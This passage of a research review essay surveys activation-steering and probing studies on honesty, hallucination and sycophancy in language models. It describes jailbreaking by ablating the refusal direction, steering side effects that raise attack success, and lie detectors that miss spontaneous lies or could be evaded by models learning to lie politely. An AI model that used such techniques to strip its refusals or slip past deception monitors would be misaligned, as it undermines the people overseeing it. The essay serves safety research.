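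The worst case occurred in Llama under conditional steering, which adds the vector only when a prompt's activations resemble a chosen pattern. Steering against contradictions left the model partly jailbroken, much more likely to agree with toxic statements about social groups, and worse at judging simple moral dilemmas. If these faults lay on the same axis as hallucination, steering against hallucination should have reduced them too.

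One possible explanation is that some prompts in the hallucination data contain text that contradicts what the model has learned, and the correct answer is whatever the text says. Steering towards such answers may teach the model to defer to the prompt, which could also make it comply with harmful requests and agree with toxic statements. Such steering is also a poor stand-in for honesty, because it favours answers that the model represents as false.

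### Why a single axis doesn't fit

Siu and colleagues also jailbroke the models by ablating the refusal direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Llama then agreed with toxic statements much more often and its moral judgement became much worse, but Qwen barely changed on either measure. Jailbreaking therefore doesn't always make a model more toxic. The most consistent damage was to social behaviours, with more sycophancy and more attempts to prolong conversations.

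Side effects also depend on how researchers compute the vector. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama against unsupported claims, adding the first principal component also reduced contradictions of the prompt, while adding a difference of means from multiple-choice answers increased them. They suggest that unrelated concepts may share parts of the activation space, but did not test this.

Overlap with the refusal direction explains many side effects of steering better than a general misbehaviour direction does. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with vectors for traits including sycophancy, hallucination and self-awareness, and measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. In the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, a vector's effect on attack success correlated at −0.92 to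 −0.95 with its cosine similarity to the refusal direction. The 3-billion-parameter model showed no such relationship.

Small overlaps with the refusal direction had large effects on attack success. In Qwen 2.5 14B, a difference of 0.1 between two vectors' cosines with that direction corresponded to an expected difference of about 18 percentage points in attack success per unit of steering strength. A trait's meaning was a poor guide to how steering towards it would affect refusal. For example, steering towards hostility to LGBTQ people generally made models refuse more harmful requests, perhaps because hateful text resembles the requests they have learned to refuse. An honesty vector that changes how a model responds to harmful requests may likewise overlap with the refusal direction without containing a general misbehaviour component.

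### A hallucination vector that restores refusal

The best evidence for a helpful side effect comes from adding a vector during training. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that teaches hallucination while adding the hallucination persona vector to their activations, then removed the vector before testing. The vector is meant to supply the trait during training, so that the weights change less to produce it.

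| Model | Attack success without steering | Attack success at the strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The vector did much less to prevent hallucination itself, with the trait score staying at 70% or above. Most of the fall in attack success came at strengths where that score was still above 96%. General knowledge and coherence barely changed, so the usual checks for damage would have missed this side effect.

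This pattern could come from a direction shared by fabrication and wider misconduct, but it could also come from overlap with refusal. The persona vector also points away from the helpful assistant character, so adding it during training may have reduced how far training moved the weights away from that character. Tang and colleagues did not compare the persona vector with a random vector, and each result comes from one training run.

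The sycophancy vector had small and inconsistent effects. Attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9% in Llama, fell from 20% to 14% in the smaller Qwen model, and was 48% before and after in the larger one. The sycophancy data had damaged refusal less, so there was less to repair.

These results can be consistent with the jailbroken Llama in *SteeringSafety*, because reducing "hallucination" meant something different in each experiment. Tang and colleagues used a persona vector and compared each model with a version already damaged by fine-tuning, while Siu and colleagues used a vector for contradicting the prompt and steered the original model.

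### General truth directions detect better than they steer

A narrower direction might change honesty with fewer side effects. Ying and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B with one general truth direction and with 14 specific ones.

For the steering test, they used 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured how much steering changed

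log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07, so the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one rose by about 5% with the specific directions and fell by about 7% with the general one. When the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, the specific directions increased the difference by about 0.10 and the general direction reduced it by about 0.11. The successful directions made the wrong answers less likely without changing the probability of the correct ones.

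Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions may be enough for monitoring but that steering seems to need specific ones. They suggest that a general direction may be a mixture of specific directions, and that only the specific ones influence the model's answers. The choice of test probably contributed too, because the questions were about facts. This suits directions computed from factual statements, while the general direction also reflected sycophantic lies. The direction specific to sycophancy reduced accuracy even more than the general one did.

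"General" here means general across kinds of falsehood, but one of Ying and colleagues' datasets covered wider misconduct. It described acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, such as telling a jury the correct information. Probes trained on it transferred well to true and false statements about facts, definitions, logic and fiction, and probes trained on those statements transferred back. This supports some shared representation of right and wrong, but it could also be a representation of correctness in general, and some examples of good behaviour are about honesty. Ying and colleagues did not test whether steering with a truth direction changes how ethically a model behaves.

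### A cosine weighted by the data

The weighted cosine that Ying and colleagues prefer is also a much better guide than the ordinary one to whether a probe will work on another probe's data:

weighted cosine of a and b = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the probes' directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. A probe's score for an activation x is a·x, so aᵀΣb is the covariance of the two probes' scores and aᵀΣa is the variance of the first probe's scores. The weighted cosine is therefore the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same texts. If that correlation is high, the probes rank the texts in a similar order, and a probe that works on its own data will usually work on the other probe's data.

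Suppose activations vary along only two dimensions, with a variance of 25 along the first and 1 along the second. Let a = (0.6, 0.8) and b = (0.6, −0.8). Their ordinary cosine is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, which suggests that they point in somewhat opposing directions. Weighting each dimension by its variance gives a cosine of (9 − 0.64)/(9 + 0.64), or 0.87, because almost all the variation is along the first dimension, where a and b have the same value.

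In Llama 3.3 70B, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Calculating the weighted cosine requires a probe trained on the target dataset, so researchers can't use it to predict transfer to a kind of lie they have no examples of.

Researchers need the weighted cosine to compare detectors, but it is less suitable for predicting the immediate effect of steering. Adding a vector moves activations along all its dimensions, including those that hardly vary in normal text. Researchers therefore need the ordinary cosine to calculate how far a push along one direction moves the activations along another. In the example, a push of 10 along a moves the activation by −2.8 along b, although the two probes usually agree. A lying direction could likewise detect cruelty well and still be the wrong vector for reducing it.

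### Role vectors that rival a targeted vector

Broad directions sometimes steer well. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy with vectors for a sceptic, a judge and a devil's advocate from the library released with the Assistant Axis. They compared these with a vector made from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. They tested Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B on philosophical questions after the user had stated an opinion.

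On average, the role vectors had 68% of the targeted vector's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen, measured by how strongly the model preferred the user's answer. This seems to contradict Ying and colleagues' finding that specific directions steer better, but the two studies used different models and measures, and agreeing with someone about philosophy need not involve lying.

The Qwen result is also less convincing because random vectors reduced sycophancy too. The average change was −1.93 for the three roles, −1.97 for the targeted vector and −0.76 for random vectors of the same length as the role vectors. Random vectors had little effect in Gemma, so Gemma provides better evidence that the roles themselves matter.

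These results don't support a general direction for good character either. All the role vectors had an absolute cosine similarity below 0.17 with the targeted vector, so steering in nearly perpendicular directions had similar effects. Steering towards conformist roles, such as a peacekeeper, did not reliably increase sycophancy. Steering with the scientist and contrarian vectors reduced it in both models, but this required steering towards these roles in Gemma and away from them in Qwen.

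In a small check, Qwen still answered all 16 factual claims correctly with the sceptic and judge vectors applied, so it had not started to disagree with everything. Kelkar and colleagues did not test for other side effects, such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, so a role vector may reduce flattery while changing much else about the model's character.

### When steering changes judgement more than conduct

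A vector can also change how a model judges deception without making it more deceptive. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared directions for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations in Llama 3.1 8B, testing each as a detector and as a steering vector. For steering, they measured whether the steered model judged a transcript to show the behaviour, and had another model score how strongly the steered model's new answers showed it.

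For deception and high stakes, logistic regression gave the best detector on new kinds of data, but steering with a difference of means shifted judgement most. The order was reversed for sycophancy, where a difference of means detected best and a form of logistic regression steered best. This may be because the sycophantic and candid replies differed mainly in their last word. The comparison is incomplete because Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with the direction that detected sycophancy best.

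The deception vector changed the model's judgement of transcripts like those used to make it by up to 1.53 times the normal gap between honest and deceptive examples. On new scenarios, it changed the deceptiveness of the model's answers by at most 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. For sycophancy, one steering intervention raised the behaviour score from about 1 to 9.42 on maths questions but made the model less likely to call a transcript sycophantic. The intervention also lowered the model's coherence score to 4.17, so it affected more than sycophancy.

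A shared direction for recognising lies and cruelty may therefore have little effect on whether a model lies or is cruel. The study steered towards each fault but did not measure whether the deception vector changed sycophancy, or whether the sycophancy vector changed deception. Its results therefore do not show whether steering towards honesty would reduce other misconduct.

### Steering along the shared part

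The overlap might help a developer who wants a model to be both more honest and less harmful. A single intervention along the shared part could improve both, and it might also work on kinds of lies that a narrow vector misses. Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector removed up to about half of a misaligned model's bad answers, which suggests that this benefit is possible. The hallucination vector that restored refusal during fine-tuning is also encouraging.

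The drawback is less control over what changes. A novelist might want a model to write a brutal character who tells the truth, but steering towards good character could make him gentler. The shared part may also be a weak way to change honesty, as the general truth direction was in Ying and colleagues' test. None of these experiments steered with only the part that an honesty vector shares with a misbehaviour direction, so both the benefit and the loss of control remain predictions.

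### Removing the shared part

Projection is the obvious way to change honesty alone, and it can work for other traits. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) studied vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness that made models easier to jailbreak. They first removed the known refusal direction from each vector. In a second version, they instead removed a learned direction, trained so that the resulting vector would keep its steering effect and the model would still refuse harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. The table gives average attack success across the three traits and seven ways of presenting harmful requests.

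| Vector | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The new vectors kept on average 88% to 113% of the original steering effect, so most of the safety cost could be separated from the intended change. Removing the known refusal direction was much less effective. The same could happen with honesty if a developer removes an "evil" persona vector, because that vector may not contain what causes the side effects.

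Removing too much is also risky. For power-seeking in the smaller Qwen model, removing one learned direction barely changed the steering effect, from 1.10 to 1.11 points, but removing two reduced it to 0.49. For one Llama vector, Li and Kasneci dropped both the requirement to keep the steering effect and the limit on extra refusals, and refusals of harmless requests rose by about 50 percentage points. An honesty vector treated this way might look safe only because the model refuses to answer.

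*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) provides closer evidence on truthfulness, though it concerns damage to ability instead of misconduct. The paper tests steering the queries that determine which earlier tokens an attention head draws on. In Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary steering raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 46.1 to 66.1, but accuracy on school maths problems, averaged across the steering tasks, fell from 75.2% to 22.5%. The steering had drawn attention away from important tokens, such as a price given in the question.

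Luo and colleagues then removed only the components that caused this shift, and only in the fifth of attention heads most at risk. The truthfulness score stayed at 65.9 and maths accuracy recovered to 66.6%. When they tried to remove every effect on attention, the steering largely stopped working. Projection can therefore preserve a change in truthfulness if it removes the right components. However, nobody in these studies removed a general misbehaviour direction from an honesty vector and then measured both lying and cruelty.

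### Steering only when a gate fires

A gate applies the steering vector only when it detects a likely problem. Its main benefit is fewer side effects on ordinary conversations. When Siu and colleagues suppressed refusal, gated steering worked as well as their strongest ungated setting, and its side effects were close to those of a more cautious setting. For hallucination, gated steering was usually the most effective setting and added only minor side effects. Mirror steering applies a similar idea to honesty by moving only tokens on the dishonest side of a boundary.

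A bad vector is still unsafe when a gate applies it, as the partly jailbroken Llama showed. A gate can also fire at the wrong time. Siu and colleagues' gate worked poorly for bias because the bias prompts resembled the ordinary instructions used to calibrate it. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, a gated method scored only 58.2 on truthfulness and still reduced maths accuracy to 41.8%. Selective projection did better on both measures.

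The overlap may also cause errors in an honesty gate that uses the dishonesty direction to decide when to steer. The gate may activate when the model plays a cruel but truthful character, and it may miss a polite lie. Projecting the shared part out of both the gate and the steering vector might prevent this, but none of the studies here tested that combination.

### False alarms on villains and missed polite lies

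A lie detector has the same weakness even if nobody steers the model. Suppose its score is 0.6 times a text's villainy plus 0.8 times its dishonesty. A rude but honest answer with villainy 3 and dishonesty 0 scores 1.8, while a polite lie with villainy 0 and dishonesty 2 scores 1.6. Any threshold low enough to catch the lie will also flag the honest answer.

Researchers have tested parts of this prediction. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that deception probes often flag sarcasm, characters with mistaken beliefs, and actors or translators repeating someone else's lie. These are false alarms, because the texts involve no intent to deceive. But most of the texts contain false statements, and the results don't show whether rudeness alone would trigger the probes.

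Lie detectors also often miss lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested a detector that separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly. At the threshold used, the detector caught only 9% of spontaneous lies in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 2% in a 70-billion-parameter one. A detector that responds to a villainous persona would miss lies told by an ordinary assistant, but so would one that responds to traces of an instruction to lie.

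| Situation | Predicted error | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| A rude speaker tells the truth | False alarm | Not directly |
| A speaker is sarcastic or recites a lie | False alarm | Yes, and often found |
| An assistant lies politely without instructions | Missed lie | Partly, since the tests did not vary politeness |
| Steering makes a model kinder but no more honest | Lower lie score | Not in these studies |

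The last error could occur when developers use steering and monitoring together. If the lie detector's direction overlaps with the misbehaviour direction, steering the activations away from misbehaviour lowers the detector's score even if the model's answers stay the same. Developers would need to recalibrate the detector on lies and honest answers from the steered model.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a way to create lies without a villainous tone, which is to find multiple-choice questions that a model answers the same way ten times out of ten, then add a hint that makes it switch to another answer. Researchers can't tell from the transcript alone whether the model believes its answer. To separate lying from villainy, they could have the model give both the original and switched answers in a polite voice and in a rude one. A lie detector should respond to the change of answer in both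 voices, while a villainy detector should respond mainly to the change of voice.

Using a detector as a training signal before it passes such a test is risky, because penalising every flagged answer may teach a model to lie more politely rather than to stop lying.
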